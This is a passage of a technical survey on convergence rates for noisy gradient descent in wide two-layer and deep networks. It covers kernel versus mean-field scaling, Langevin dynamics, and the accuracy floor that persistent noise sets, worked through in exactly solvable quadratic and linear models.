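# Convergence rates for noisy gradient descent on wide neural networks, and the accuracy floor set by noise

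## The algorithm, the two wide-network limits and the noiseless rate

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known answers, or labels, on a set of examples. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly takes a short step in the direction that lowers the average error fastest. This average error, called the training loss, is a non-convex function of the weights, so classical optimisation theory cannot rule out that the method stalls in a poor local minimum. However, large networks seldom stall, and they reach almost zero training loss even when the labels are random.

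Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) explained that observation for one case in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. They proved that gradient descent without noise drives the loss of a very wide two-layer network to zero exponentially fast. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) proved that gradient descent with random noise reaches a global optimum of a noise-dependent objective in the limit of infinite width. Their general theorem does not give a convergence rate.

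Convergence rates for noisy gradient descent came later. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020) proved one for infinitely wide two-layer networks in *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks*, and Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) proved one for deep networks of finite width in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*. In both theorems, the bound on the loss falls exponentially, which is called linear convergence in optimisation theory because the error shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time. The bound then levels off at a positive value, the accuracy floor, which depends on the noise.

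### The network and its noisy update

Most of the theory concerns a network with two layers and m neurons:

f(x) = (α/m) Σⱼ uⱼ h(θⱼ, x).

Neuron j computes a feature h(θⱼ, x) of the input x, for instance tanh(θⱼ·x), and adds it to the output with weight uⱼ. Write wⱼ = (θⱼ, uⱼ) for the D parameters of neuron j. The number α is the output scaling, which may depend on the width m. For n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the residual vector r has entries rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, and the squared loss is

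L = (1/2n)‖r‖².

An over-parameterised network has many more parameters than examples and can make every residual zero. Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights, here (τ/2m) Σⱼ‖wⱼ‖². Call the penalised loss Q. All neurons start as independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, and each noisy step is

wⱼ ← wⱼ − ηm∇ⱼQ + √(2ητ) gⱼ,

where η is the step size, ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to neuron j's parameters and gⱼ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector.

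The update multiplies the gradient by m to cancel a factor of 1/m in ∇ⱼQ, which arises because each neuron contributes only a fraction α/m of the output. Chen and colleagues, from whom this form of the network comes, leave m out of their printed algorithm, but their equation for its infinite-width limit has no 1/m and so requires the factor. In a wide network at fixed α, the printed version would make the data's effect on each neuron shrink like 1/m while the noise stayed the same size, so the neurons would diffuse without learning. The omission does not affect their theorems, which concern the limiting equation. Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, includes the factor in the update and proves that it matches the limiting form.

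### Injected noise, mini-batch noise and the Gibbs distribution

The term gⱼ is injected noise. The programmer adds it, and its strength stays the same however small the loss becomes. Practical training mostly has noise of a different origin: it computes each gradient on a random subset of the examples, a mini-batch, whose gradient differs from the full one. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review, approximate this mini-batch noise by

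dw = −∇L dt + √(η/S) C(w)^(1/2) dB,

where S is the batch size, B is Brownian motion and C(w) is the covariance of the single-example gradients at w. This covariance changes from place to place and is larger in some directions than in others. Under squared loss it can also vanish. Example i contributes the gradient rᵢ∇f(xᵢ), so a network that fits every example exactly has no mini-batch noise left. Injected noise does not fade in this way.

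Letting the step size go to zero turns the injected-noise update into Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow plus Brownian motion. In its general form,

dw = −∇E(w) dt + √(2/β) dB.

Under mild conditions on the energy E, the distribution of w converges to the Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−βE(w)). Low-energy regions receive most of the probability, and a larger β concentrates it further. With a single parameter and E = w²/2, the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian with variance 1/β. Theorists study Langevin dynamics in large part because its limiting distribution has this exact formula. Tsipory and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Langevin dynamics is not the continuous-time limit of ordinary mini-batch training. Mini-batch noise would lead to a Gibbs distribution of this kind if its covariance were constant and equal in all directions, but Huang and Deng stress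 that in general it is neither.

The formula also explains why the update above matches the strength of the weight decay to that of the noise. If the weight decay has the right strength relative to the noise, the Gibbs distribution of the whole network is the initial Gaussian density multiplied by exp(−βL) and normalised. Training then shifts the initial distribution towards weights with low loss. Tsipory and colleagues choose their weight decay for this property.

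### Two ways to state the noise strength

Papers report the strength of injected noise in two conventions, and a theorem can look quite different in each. The per-neuron temperature τ goes with the mean-field update, in which the gradient carries the factor m:

dwⱼ = −m∇ⱼQ dt + √(2τ) dBⱼ.

The inverse temperature β describes the whole network and goes with the plain gradient:

dwⱼ = −∇ⱼQ ds + √(2/β) dBⱼ.

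A change of clock turns one into the other. Set s = mt, so that dt = ds/m. The drift m∇ⱼQ dt becomes ∇ⱼQ ds, and the noise variance 2τ dt becomes (2τ/m) ds. Matching this with 2/β gives

β = m/τ.

This is a calculation from the two forms of the equation, and neither paper states it as a theorem. The Gibbs distribution provides a check, because rescaling time does not change the stationary distribution. With β = m/τ, the penalty contributes β(τ/2m)Σⱼ‖wⱼ‖² = ½Σⱼ‖wⱼ‖² to the exponent, which matches the exponent of the standard Gaussian used to initialize the neurons.

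For a network of 10,000 neurons, τ = 0.01 corresponds to β = 1,000,000, and one unit of time on the per-neuron clock corresponds to 10,000 units on the plain one. Widening a network at fixed τ lowers its whole-network temperature, whereas the temperature of each neuron rises if β is fixed instead. A limit "as m grows with the noise held fixed" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which of the two is fixed. The conversion assumes that both descriptions use the same weights. Absorbing the factor α/m into the output weights and then adding equal noise to every weight gives a different process.

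Mei and colleagues (2018) use β for a per-neuron inverse temperature, roughly 1/τ. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, divide the temperature by D, the number of parameters per neuron. In both papers, the update has half the noise variance that the limiting equation implies.

| Work | Noise symbol | Gradient in the update | Per-neuron temperature |
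|---|---|---|---|
| Chizat | τ | multiplied by m | τ |
| Chen and colleagues | λ, also the weight decay | multiplied by m, once corrected | λ, for a loss without the factor ½ |
| Mei and colleagues (2018) | β, per neuron | without the 1/m | 1/β in the limiting equation |
| Mei and colleagues (2019) | τ/D | without the 1/m | τ/D in the limiting equation |
| Tsipory and colleagues | β, whole network | plain | m/β |

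### What the output scaling α does to the neurons

The kernel regime and the mean-field regime are two descriptions of very wide networks, and for the two-layer network α decides which one applies. The tangent kernel makes the difference visible. It is the n × n matrix K whose entry for examples i and k is the inner product of the two output gradients:

Kᵢₖ = ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xₖ).

The entry measures how far a step that changes the output on example k also changes the output on example i. In the two-layer network K = (α²/m)H, where H is an average over neurons of the quantity

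uⱼ²∇h(θⱼ, xᵢ)·∇h(θⱼ, xₖ) + h(θⱼ, xᵢ)h(θⱼ, xₖ).

Because H is an average, it depends on the neurons only through their distribution.

Without noise or weight decay, each neuron moves at a speed proportional to α on the per-neuron clock, because α multiplies its effect on the output. The residuals shrink at a rate proportional to α², with one factor of α from the neurons' speed and the other from the output's sensitivity to the neurons. Fitting the data therefore takes a time of order 1/α², during which a neuron travels a distance of order α · 1/α² = 1/α.

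Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, proved theorems about this scaling for general smooth models. If the initial output is zero, then over any fixed interval of suitably rescaled time, the parameters move by O(1/α) and the output stays within O(1/α) of that of the linearised model, which keeps only the first-order dependence on the weights. They call this lazy training. For two-layer networks whose random initial features average to zero, they bound the departure from linearity by a term of order 1/√m + 1/α in the notation used here. Any α that grows without limit as the network widens therefore leads to the kernel regime. The common choice is α = √m, which is also the scaling in the theorem of Du and colleagues.

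In the kernel regime, each neuron keeps almost the same feature it had at random initialisation, and the network fits the data through many tiny, coordinated changes. K hardly changes, and the network behaves like a linear model. At α = 1, the mean-field scaling, each neuron moves a distance that does not shrink with width. It can turn towards directions that matter for the task, so the features change. Huang and Deng show this contrast for a target function built from two features. The neurons move far and line up with the two target directions under mean-field scaling, but stay close to where they began under kernel scaling.

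The kernel regime makes proofs easier but can make networks perform worse. In an experiment with a three-neuron target in 100 dimensions, Chizat and colleagues found that test error rose with the scale of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model. They also found that standard image-recognition networks lost accuracy under lazy training. A fast rate in this regime is therefore weak evidence about why practical networks succeed.

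A network can also move from one regime to the other during training. Mei and colleagues (2019) show that, for a suitable scaling of the initial weights, the mean-field equation produces kernel behaviour early in training and departs from it later.

### Distances between distributions of neurons

Mean-field theory replaces the list of m neurons with a probability distribution p over the parameters of a single neuron. Its theorems repeatedly use two measures to compare such distributions.

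The KL divergence is KL(p‖q) = ∫ p log(p/q), which is zero only when p and q agree. Shifting a unit-variance Gaussian on the line by a distance a gives a KL divergence of a²/2.

The Wasserstein distance W₂(p, q) is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that probability mass can travel in moving from p to q. Two point masses a distance a > 0 apart have W₂ = a, whereas their KL divergence is infinite.

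The KL divergence enters the training objective directly. For an infinitely wide network, the noisy update with weight decay decreases the free energy

L(p) + τ KL(p‖p₀),

where p₀ is the Gaussian starting distribution. Noise thus acts as a penalty on departing from p₀. Chizat gives the minimiser in a general form, which for the two-layer network reads

p*(θ, u) ∝ p₀(θ, u) exp(−(α/nτ) Σᵢ rᵢ u h(θ, xᵢ)).

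This is a Gibbs distribution for one neuron, but the residuals rᵢ depend on p*, so the formula defines p* only implicitly.

### The exponential rate without noise

The source of the exponential rate is easiest to find with noise and weight decay both absent. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the output gradients ∇f(xᵢ), so that K = JJᵀ. Under the plain gradient the weights follow

dw/dt = −∇L = −(1/n)Jᵀr.

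By the chain rule the residuals follow

dr/dt = J dw/dt = −(1/n)Kr.

Differentiating the loss then gives

dL/dt = (1/n) rᵀ(dr/dt) = −(1/n²) rᵀKr.

Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of K stays at or above a positive number Λ. Then rᵀKr ≥ Λ‖r‖², and since ‖r‖² = 2nL,

dL/dt ≤ −(2Λ/n)L, and so L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−2Λt/n).

The loss falls to a millionth of its starting value within about 13.8 · n/(2Λ) units of time. On the per-neuron clock, mK = α²H replaces K, and the decay rate becomes 2α²/n times a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of H.

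The derivation does not use convexity. If Λ is positive, every nonzero residual vector gives a nonzero gradient, so the weights cannot stop moving while an error remains. A positive Λ also requires at least as many parameters as examples, because otherwise K would have a zero eigenvalue. The difficulty is that the derivation assumes the eigenvalue bound, but K depends on the weights, which move during training, and the rate holds only while the bound does.

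### How the classical proofs kept the kernel stable

Du and colleagues proved the bound by showing that every weight vector stays near its starting value. Their neurons use the ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, and they train only the inner weights. The smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width matrix H at initialisation, λ₀, is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. If the width is of order (n²/λ₀²) log(n/δ), the smallest eigenvalue of the finite network's matrix is at least ¾λ₀ at initialisation, with probability 1 − δ.

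The next step bounds how far neurons can move without changing the kernel H too much. A ReLU neuron affects H only through the examples on which it is active. If a neuron moves by at most R, it can switch on or off for an example only when its initial input on that example was within R of zero. Under Gaussian initialization, this has probability at most 2R/√(2π). Few neurons therefore switch when R is small, and with R = cδλ₀/n² for a small constant c, the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2.

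The last step bounds how far the weights move. While the eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the residuals and gradients decay exponentially. Integrating this decay shows that each neuron's weights move a total distance of at most a constant times √n‖r(0)‖/(√m λ₀), which shrinks as the network widens. Once this bound is smaller than R, the weights stay close enough to their initial values to keep the eigenvalue above λ₀/2, so the exponential decay continues throughout training. The theorem holds for a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). In a version for discrete steps of size η, the squared error shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ₀/2 per step.

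For 1,000 examples, the factor n⁶ in that width is alone 10¹⁸. Later work has reduced the requirement. Tsipory and colleagues list n^(5/3) for shallow networks and n² for deep ones as the best orders available under the standard parameterisation. For the same data, these would mean about 100,000 and 1,000,000 neurons per layer, before constants.

*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extended the same argument to networks with many layers and bounded the width needed for each layer's random kernel matrix to be close to its infinite-width value. *Gram-Gauss-Newton Method* (2019) applied the argument to a different optimiser, again at widths where the weights move very little compared with their initial size. Chizat and colleagues showed that the argument also works without extreme width. For any smooth model whose tangent kernel is positive definite at the start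 and whose initial output is small enough, a sufficiently large α gives exponential convergence for strongly convex losses, and the weights still barely move.

### Why persistent noise and weight decay break the argument

The bound on travel relies on gradients that die away. Injected noise does not die away, and a calculation with the data removed shows how badly the bound then fails. Without the loss term, a neuron on the per-neuron clock follows

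dw = −τw dt + √(2τ) dB.

Without the data term, a neuron started from a standard Gaussian has mean squared distance 2D(1 − e^(−τt)) from its starting point. This rises towards 2D, the value for two independent draws. For a neuron with 100 parameters, the typical distance therefore approaches about 14, whereas the radius R that Du and colleagues allow is below one millionth when n = 1,000. Neither number depends on the width m, but extra width can help early in training. At α = √m and fixed τ, the data term fits the examples in a time of order 1/m, before the noise has carried the neurons far. The classical argument could then cover an early stretch of training, but not all later times.

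Weight decay is an obstacle even without noise. It pulls each weight towards zero throughout training and generally shifts the optimum away from zero loss, so the residuals settle at nonzero values and the data gradients no longer have a finite integral. Chen and colleagues cite both obstacles as the reason standard kernel proofs exclude regularisers and large noise. Noise also adds positive terms to dL/dt, which cause the accuracy floor.

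In the example without data, however, the neurons are always a sample from the same standard Gaussian. Each neuron ends far from its starting point, but their distribution does not change, and H depends only on that distribution. Chen and colleagues therefore require only that the distribution of neurons stay close to the initial one, which allows individual weights to move far.

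## Why constant noise leaves a floor: exactly solvable cases

Without noise, the training loss satisfies dL/dt ≤ −(2Λ/n)L and decays to zero. Injected noise adds a term that does not shrink with the loss. In its simplest form the inequality becomes

dE[L]/dt ≤ −aE[L] + b,

where E[L] is the loss averaged over the noise and the starting weights, and a and b are positive constants. Multiplying both sides by e^(at) and collecting terms gives

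d/dt(e^(at) E[L]) ≤ b e^(at).

Integrating from 0 to t then yields

E[L(t)] ≤ b/a + (E[L(0)] − b/a) e^(−at).

The bound approaches b/a exponentially, at rate a. At b/a, the descent term −aE[L] cancels the noise term b. The bound follows from a form of Grönwall's inequality, which Tsipory and colleagues use at the end of their proof. Most of the proof shows that a deep network satisfies an inequality with these two terms.

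The constant b comes from the curvature of the loss. Over a short time dt, the noise in Langevin dynamics moves each weight by a random amount with mean zero and variance 2dt/β. On a straight slope, moves up and moves down would cancel on average. In a valley with curvature h they do not, because a move of size δ away from the bottom adds ½hδ² in either direction. Itô's formula, the chain rule for random processes, sums this effect over all weights:

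dE[L]/dt = −E‖∇L‖² + (1/β)E[ΔL].

Here ΔL is the Laplacian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. Weight decay would add a further term.

### One quadratic valley

For a single weight with loss L = ½hθ², the squared gradient is h²θ² = 2hL and the Laplacian is h. The formula becomes an equality with constant coefficients:

dE[L]/dt = −2hE[L] + h/β.

So a = 2h, b = h/β and the floor is 1/(2β). Since 1/β is the temperature, the expected loss settles at half the temperature, whatever the curvature. At β = 100 the floor is 0.005 for both h = 1 and h = 100. The weight stays closer to the bottom in the steeper valley, but a given displacement raises the loss proportionally more, and the two effects cancel. Curvature changes only how fast the loss reaches the floor, and the steeper valley gets there 100 times sooner.

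With several independent quadratic directions, each contributes 1/(2β) to the floor, which physicists call equipartition. An exactly flat direction contributes nothing, while a nearly flat one approaches its full share slowly. If a direction with curvature h starts at its minimum, its contribution at time t is (1/(2β))(1 − e^(−2ht)), which is about ht/β while ht is small. So in a training run of length t, only directions with curvature well above 1/(2t) contribute nearly their full share.

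### An over-parameterised linear model

The next model has many weights and a loss of the same form as the network's:

L = (1/2n)‖Jθ − y‖².

The matrix J has n rows, one per example, and more columns than rows. It has full row rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, so K = JJᵀ is positive definite and some θ fits every label exactly. A network in the kernel regime behaves approximately like this model. Without weight decay, the residuals r = Jθ − y follow

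dr = −(1/n)Kr dt + √(2/β) J dB.

Their mean decays to zero, and their covariance matrix Σ obeys

dΣ/dt = −(1/n)(KΣ + ΣK) + (2/β)K.

Substituting Σ = (n/β)I makes the first term −(2/β)K, which cancels the second. Because K is positive definite, no other stationary solution exists. Every residual thus ends with variance n/β, and residuals on different examples are uncorrelated, however similar the inputs are. The stationary loss is

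E[L] = (1/2n) tr Σ = n/(2β).

This result is calculated directly here rather than taken from the literature. It agrees with the single-valley case, since the loss has exactly n curved directions and each contributes 1/(2β). The floor is therefore proportional to the number of examples, n. Extra parameters don't change it because they add only flat directions, in which the weights diffuse ever farther without changing any output. As a result, the weights have no stationary distribution here, although the residuals do.

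The floor is 0.05 at β = 10n, 0.01 at β = 50n and 0.005 at β = 100n. Reaching a target loss ε requires β to be at least n/(2ε). For 1,000 examples and ε = 0.005, β must be at least 100,000.

Weight decay changes the result in two ways. Suppose the penalty is (1/2β)‖θ‖², the strength that matches a standard Gaussian start, and let kᵢ be the eigenvalues of K. Each direction then contributes only a fraction qᵢ/(1 + qᵢ) of 1/(2β), where qᵢ = βkᵢ/n. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (2025) contains a term of this kind for linear regression with weight decay, in the case of more examples than parameters. The second change is a shift: the penalty keeps the average residuals away from zero, which adds

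(1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢ²/(1 + qᵢ)²

to the loss, with yᵢ now the component of the labels along the i-th eigenvector. At β = 100n, with all kᵢ = 1 and labels of size 1, the fluctuations contribute 0.00495 and the shift only 0.00005.

If K scales as α²/m times a fixed matrix, like the two-layer network's kernel, and β = m/τ, then m cancels from qᵢ. As the width m grows at fixed τ and α, the fluctuation part shrinks like 1/m while the shift stays the same. In the linear model, the floor that remains at infinite width therefore comes entirely from weight decay.

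### Finite steps and the price of a lower floor

Computers take discrete steps, and the gradient noise in those steps need not come from a chosen temperature. Let the update for L = ½hθ² be

θ ← θ − η(hθ + ξ),

where ξ is fresh noise with mean zero and variance σ². Each step multiplies the mean squared error by (1 − ηh)² and adds η²σ². The two effects balance when the variance of θ is ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)), which gives the floor

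E[L] = ησ²/(2(2 − ηh)).

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, derive this formula to explain why training at a constant step size keeps fluctuating around the optimum. It requires 0 < ηh < 2, since larger steps overshoot by more than the original error and diverge. With h = σ = 1, halving the step size roughly halves the floor and doubles the training time:

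| Step size η | Floor | Factor on the excess loss per step | Steps to cut the excess a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.81 | 66 |
| 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.9025 | 135 |

"Excess" here means the expected loss minus its floor. Starting from θ = 10, where the loss is 50, the larger step size gives the lower expected loss for the first 80 steps, after which the smaller one does.

Reducing the step size during training, instead of keeping it fixed, removes the floor but gives up the exponential rate. For the schedule η/(2 + tηh), Hu and colleagues show that the average error and the variance both fall as 1/t. This happens because later steps inject less noise but also make less progress.

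Averaging the weights also lowers the floor, without slowing the underlying steps. Hu and colleagues give a formula by which an exponential moving average with decay 0.99 reduces the floor at η = 0.1 from 0.026 to about 0.002. Averaging cannot always remove the whole excess when the loss is not quadratic. They construct a strongly convex function, asymmetric around its minimum, on which the average position of the noisy weight differs from the minimiser, so the average converges to the wrong point.

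For small ηh the discrete floor is about ησ²/4, half of an effective temperature ησ²/2, so smaller steps lower the temperature when the gradient noise has fixed variance. But Langevin noise has size √(2η/β) per step, which corresponds to σ² = 2/(βη) and gives a floor of 1/(β(2 − ηh)). Smaller steps bring the discrete algorithm closer to Langevin dynamics, but they cannot lower this floor below 1/(2β), the limit set by the temperature.

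In several dimensions the shape of the noise matters as well as its size. For a quadratic loss with curvature matrix A and gradient noise of covariance C, Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, obtain the stationary loss

(η/2) tr[(2I − ηA)⁻¹C].

The continuous-time approximation is (η/4) tr C. It differs from the discrete formula by 5% in a direction with ηh = 0.1 and by a factor of 20 at ηh = 1.9. In simulations with 10,000 independent runs, the measured variance followed the discrete formula over the whole stable range. By the same formula, equipartition fails if the noise is stronger in steeper directions, with C proportional to A. Steep directions then contribute more to the floor than shallow ones.

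A similar dependence on step size appears in language models. In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the 124-million-parameter model GPT-2-small and lowered the step size to different final values. For the larger final step sizes η, the loss on held-out text followed 3.145 + 110η. At their main step size of 0.0006, the noise term 110η would account for about 0.066 of the loss.

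The loss improved as the final step size was reduced to about 0.00005, but rose at smaller values. Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the rise to reducing the step size too quickly for the weights to reach the lower floor. In their quadratic model, after a cut in step size, the loss approaches its new floor at a rate proportional to the new, smaller step size. The experiment used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, so the formula for gradient descent does not apply directly. However, their simplified model of Adam also predicts a floor proportional to the step size η.

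### Noise that vanishes at the optimum

The floor disappears if the noise shrinks in proportion to the error. Replace ξ by sθg, where g has mean zero and variance 1 and s measures the relative strength of the noise. Then

θ ← (1 − ηh − ηsg)θ,

and the mean squared error changes by the factor

(1 − ηh)² + η²s²

at every step. If this factor is below 1, the error decays to zero exponentially at a constant step size. With h = s = 1 and η = 0.1 the factor is 0.82. A millionfold reduction then takes 70 steps, against 66 without noise.

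Strong relative noise can still prevent convergence in mean square, because the factor is below 1 only for η < 2h/(h² + s²). For h = 1 and s = 3, this limit on η is 0.2, a tenth of the limit without noise.

Two small regression problems show where each kind of noise comes from. In both, the model is xθ and each step uses one of two examples, chosen at random. In the first, the squared inputs are 0.5 and 1.5, and the same θ* fits both labels exactly. The gradient from one example is x²(θ − θ*), so both gradients vanish at θ*. This is proportional noise with h = 1 and s = 0.5. In the second, both inputs equal 1 but the labels are +1 and −1. The best θ is 0, where the two gradients are −1 and +1. They average to zero, but each step uses only one of them, so the noise has σ = 1 even at the optimum. At η = 0.1 the loss settles 0.026 above its minimum of 0.5.

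Real gradient noise can have both parts. If its variance is σ² + s²θ², the stationary variance of θ is

ησ²/(2h − η(h² + s²)).

The proportional part amplifies the floor, but only the constant part creates it.

### The gradient variance at the optimum

The classical theory generalises the constant part to many weights. Write ℓᵢ for the loss on example i and θ* for a minimiser of the average loss. The gradient variance at the optimum is

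σ*² = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ℓᵢ(θ*)‖².

In their survey *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026), Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues state the standard bound for descent on one random example per step. The average loss must be μ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. Each ℓᵢ must be convex, with a gradient that changes by at most M per unit distance. For step sizes up to 1/(2M), after N steps,

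E‖θ_N − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)^N ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + 2ησ*²/μ.

The proof bounds the mean squared gradient of a random example by 4M(L(θ) − L(θ*)) + 2σ*². The first term shrinks with the loss, and for small enough steps the descent outweighs it. The floor comes from the second term, which does not shrink.

When σ*² = 0, every example's gradient vanishes at the same point, which is called interpolation. The bound then decays exponentially at a constant step size. *Bias-Optimal Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) sharpens the rate. At η = 2/(μ + M), each step multiplies the squared distance by at most ((M − μ)/(M + μ))², and some problems attain exactly this rate.

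Interpolation removes the floor but does not by itself give an exponential rate. For convex losses without strong convexity, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) bounds the excess loss after T steps by a term of order 1/T plus a term proportional to ησ*², up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds for every constant step size below 2/M. If σ*² = 0, the second term vanishes, but the guaranteed rate is still about 1/T, and no analysis can improve it by more than logarithmic factors.

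Under squared loss, an exact fit leaves no mini-batch noise, so over-parameterisation makes σ*² zero when it lets the model fit every example. Avetisyan and colleagues point out that having more parameters than examples does not guarantee an exact fit. For example, no model can fit two identical inputs with different labels, however many parameters it has. In the linear model above, full row rank guarantees an exact fit.

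An over-parameterised model usually has many minimisers, but *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) proves that for convex smooth losses they all give the same σ*², so the quantity is well defined. The linear model's loss has flat directions, so it is not strongly convex over all weights. However, each example's gradient is a multiple of a row of J, so the updates move the weights only within the span of those rows, whereas injected noise moves them in every direction. Within that span the loss has curvature at least Λ/n and the solution is unique. The bound of Avetisyan and colleagues then applies with μ = Λ/n and σ*² = 0, and mini-batch descent converges exponentially.

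Weight decay generally makes σ*² positive again. At the optimum of the penalised loss, the penalty's gradient cancels the average data gradient but not the gradient of each example. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, derive the resulting noise for linear regression without label noise.

A single weight shows the size of the effect. Let x have a standard Gaussian distribution, let y = x, and add the penalty (γ/2)θ². The optimum moves from 1 to 1/(1 + γ), where one example's gradient is

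(γ/(1 + γ))(1 − x²).

This averages to zero but has variance 2γ²/(1 + γ)². At γ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the noise adds about 0.000006 to the data loss, and the shift of the optimum adds about 0.00005. Both grow with the square of γ, so light weight decay leaves a floor that may be too small to notice. The exceptions are cases where the penalty does not move the optimum, such as when all labels are zero.

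### A floor in a bound and a floor in the loss

If an upper bound levels off at 0.25, the expected loss ends no higher than 0.25, but it may fall much further. In the quadratic and linear examples, the stationary values are exact, so the noise holds the expected loss at the floor. Even in these examples, the general inequality can give a level much higher than the exact one.

For the linear model without weight decay, the usual proof bounds the descent using only the smallest eigenvalue of K, which gives a = 2Λ/n. The noise term involves all the eigenvalues and equals b = tr K/(nβ). The resulting floor in the bound is

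b/a = tr K/(2Λβ),

which exceeds the true floor n/(2β) by the ratio of the average eigenvalue to the smallest. With two examples, eigenvalues 1 and 99 and β = 200, the bound levels off at 0.25 while the loss settles at 0.005. The noise accounts for the 0.005, and the rest comes from the method of proof. The classical bound is loose in the same way. For h = σ = 1 and η = 0.1, it levels off at a squared distance of 0.2, whereas the exact value is 0.053.

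The quantity that the bound controls also matters. For smooth non-convex losses, Hu and colleagues give a standard bound on the squared gradient, averaged over the first T steps:

2(L(θ₀) − L_min)/(ηT) + Mησ².

The last term is a floor for the gradient bound. The gradient can be small near a poor local minimum, so the result does not limit how high the loss may remain.

The floor applies to the expected loss, and the loss in a single run fluctuates around it. In the linear model at stationarity, 2βL has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of n squared standard Gaussians, so the loss has mean n/(2β) and relative standard deviation √(2/n). With one example, the loss often comes briefly close to zero. With 1,000 examples, the relative standard deviation is about 4.5%, so almost every measurement falls near the floor.

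Nonlinear networks have no such exact formula, and experiments help to distinguish the two kinds of floor. Tsipory and colleagues trained tanh networks with one hidden layer at β = 10n, 50n and 100n and found that the training loss plateaued at heights proportional to 1/β. This supports a real floor caused by noise. The plateau heights do not directly test the formula n/(2β), because each of the ten examples had ten outputs and therefore ten residuals.

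## The earlier mean-field results: a global optimum in the limit, without a rate

The linear model has an exact formula for its floor because its kernel never changes. Under mean-field scaling (α = 1), the features and the kernel change during training, and no comparable formula exists for a network of finite width. But in 2018 four groups showed that the distribution of neurons in a very wide network follows a simpler equation that does not depend on the width.

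### From neurons to a distribution

On the per-neuron clock, without noise or weight decay, a neuron with parameters w = (θ, u) moves with velocity −∇Ψ(w; p), where

Ψ(w; p) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ(p) u h(θ, xᵢ).

Ψ is the rate at which the loss changes when a little probability mass is added at w. The other neurons affect a neuron's velocity only through the residuals, which depend only on the distribution p of all the neurons. The neurons therefore behave like particles of a gas, each moving in a field that they all produce together.

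In any small region of parameter space, the number of neurons changes only when neurons cross the boundary. For infinitely many neurons, this bookkeeping gives

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇Ψ),

where ∇· is the divergence. Injected noise and weight decay turn it into

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇(Ψ + (τ/2)‖w‖²)) + τΔp.

The term τΔp also appears in the heat equation and spreads the neurons out. The equation is nonlinear, because Ψ itself depends on p.

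Mei and colleagues (2018) proved that stochastic gradient descent follows this equation as the width grows and the step size shrinks, provided each step uses a fresh example. If the examples are drawn at random from a finite training set, the loss in the equation is the training loss. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved a similar law of large numbers. They also showed that the trained neurons become independent in the limit, a property called propagation of chaos.

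Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, treated neurons as interacting particles and described the random fluctuations around the mean-field limit. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2019), in the literature review of *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks*, credit Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden with proving that the network's output converges over time, but not that the distribution of its parameters does.

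### Convex in the distribution, not in the weights

In terms of p, the loss is

L(p) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (∫ u h(θ, xᵢ) dp − yᵢ)².

The integral is linear in p, and the square of a linear function is convex, so L is convex. This means that the loss of a mixture of two distributions is at most the average of their losses, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture.

A network with one neuron, u tanh(θx), shows that the loss need not be convex in the weights. Suppose the labels come from tanh(x). The parameters (θ, u) = (1, 1) fit them exactly, and so do (−1, −1), because tanh is an odd function. Their midpoint, (0, 0), gives zero output and a positive loss. But a distribution with half its mass at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1) computes tanh(x) and has zero loss.

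Convexity alone does not guarantee that training succeeds. Mixing two distributions removes mass in one place and adds it in another, while gradient descent can only move each neuron continuously. Mei and colleagues (2018) point out that if the neurons occupy two separate regions for some time, the share in each region cannot change during that time. The dynamics can therefore stop at distributions that are not optimal. A stationary distribution must have ∇Ψ = 0 wherever there are neurons, but a global minimum also requires those neurons to be where Ψ is lowest.

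In the tanh example, placing all neurons at (0, 0) gives a stationary distribution, because the gradient of u tanh(θx) is zero there. This distribution has positive loss, and Ψ is negative at nearby points where there are no neurons.

Mei and colleagues (2018) showed experimentally that this kind of failure also occurs from random starts. They trained a network of 800 neurons to tell apart two Gaussian distributions with the same mean but different spreads, in 320 dimensions. With an activation function that dips before it rises, training ended at a low or a high loss, depending on the scale of the initial weights. The mean-field equation predicted both outcomes.

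### A conditional global optimum without noise

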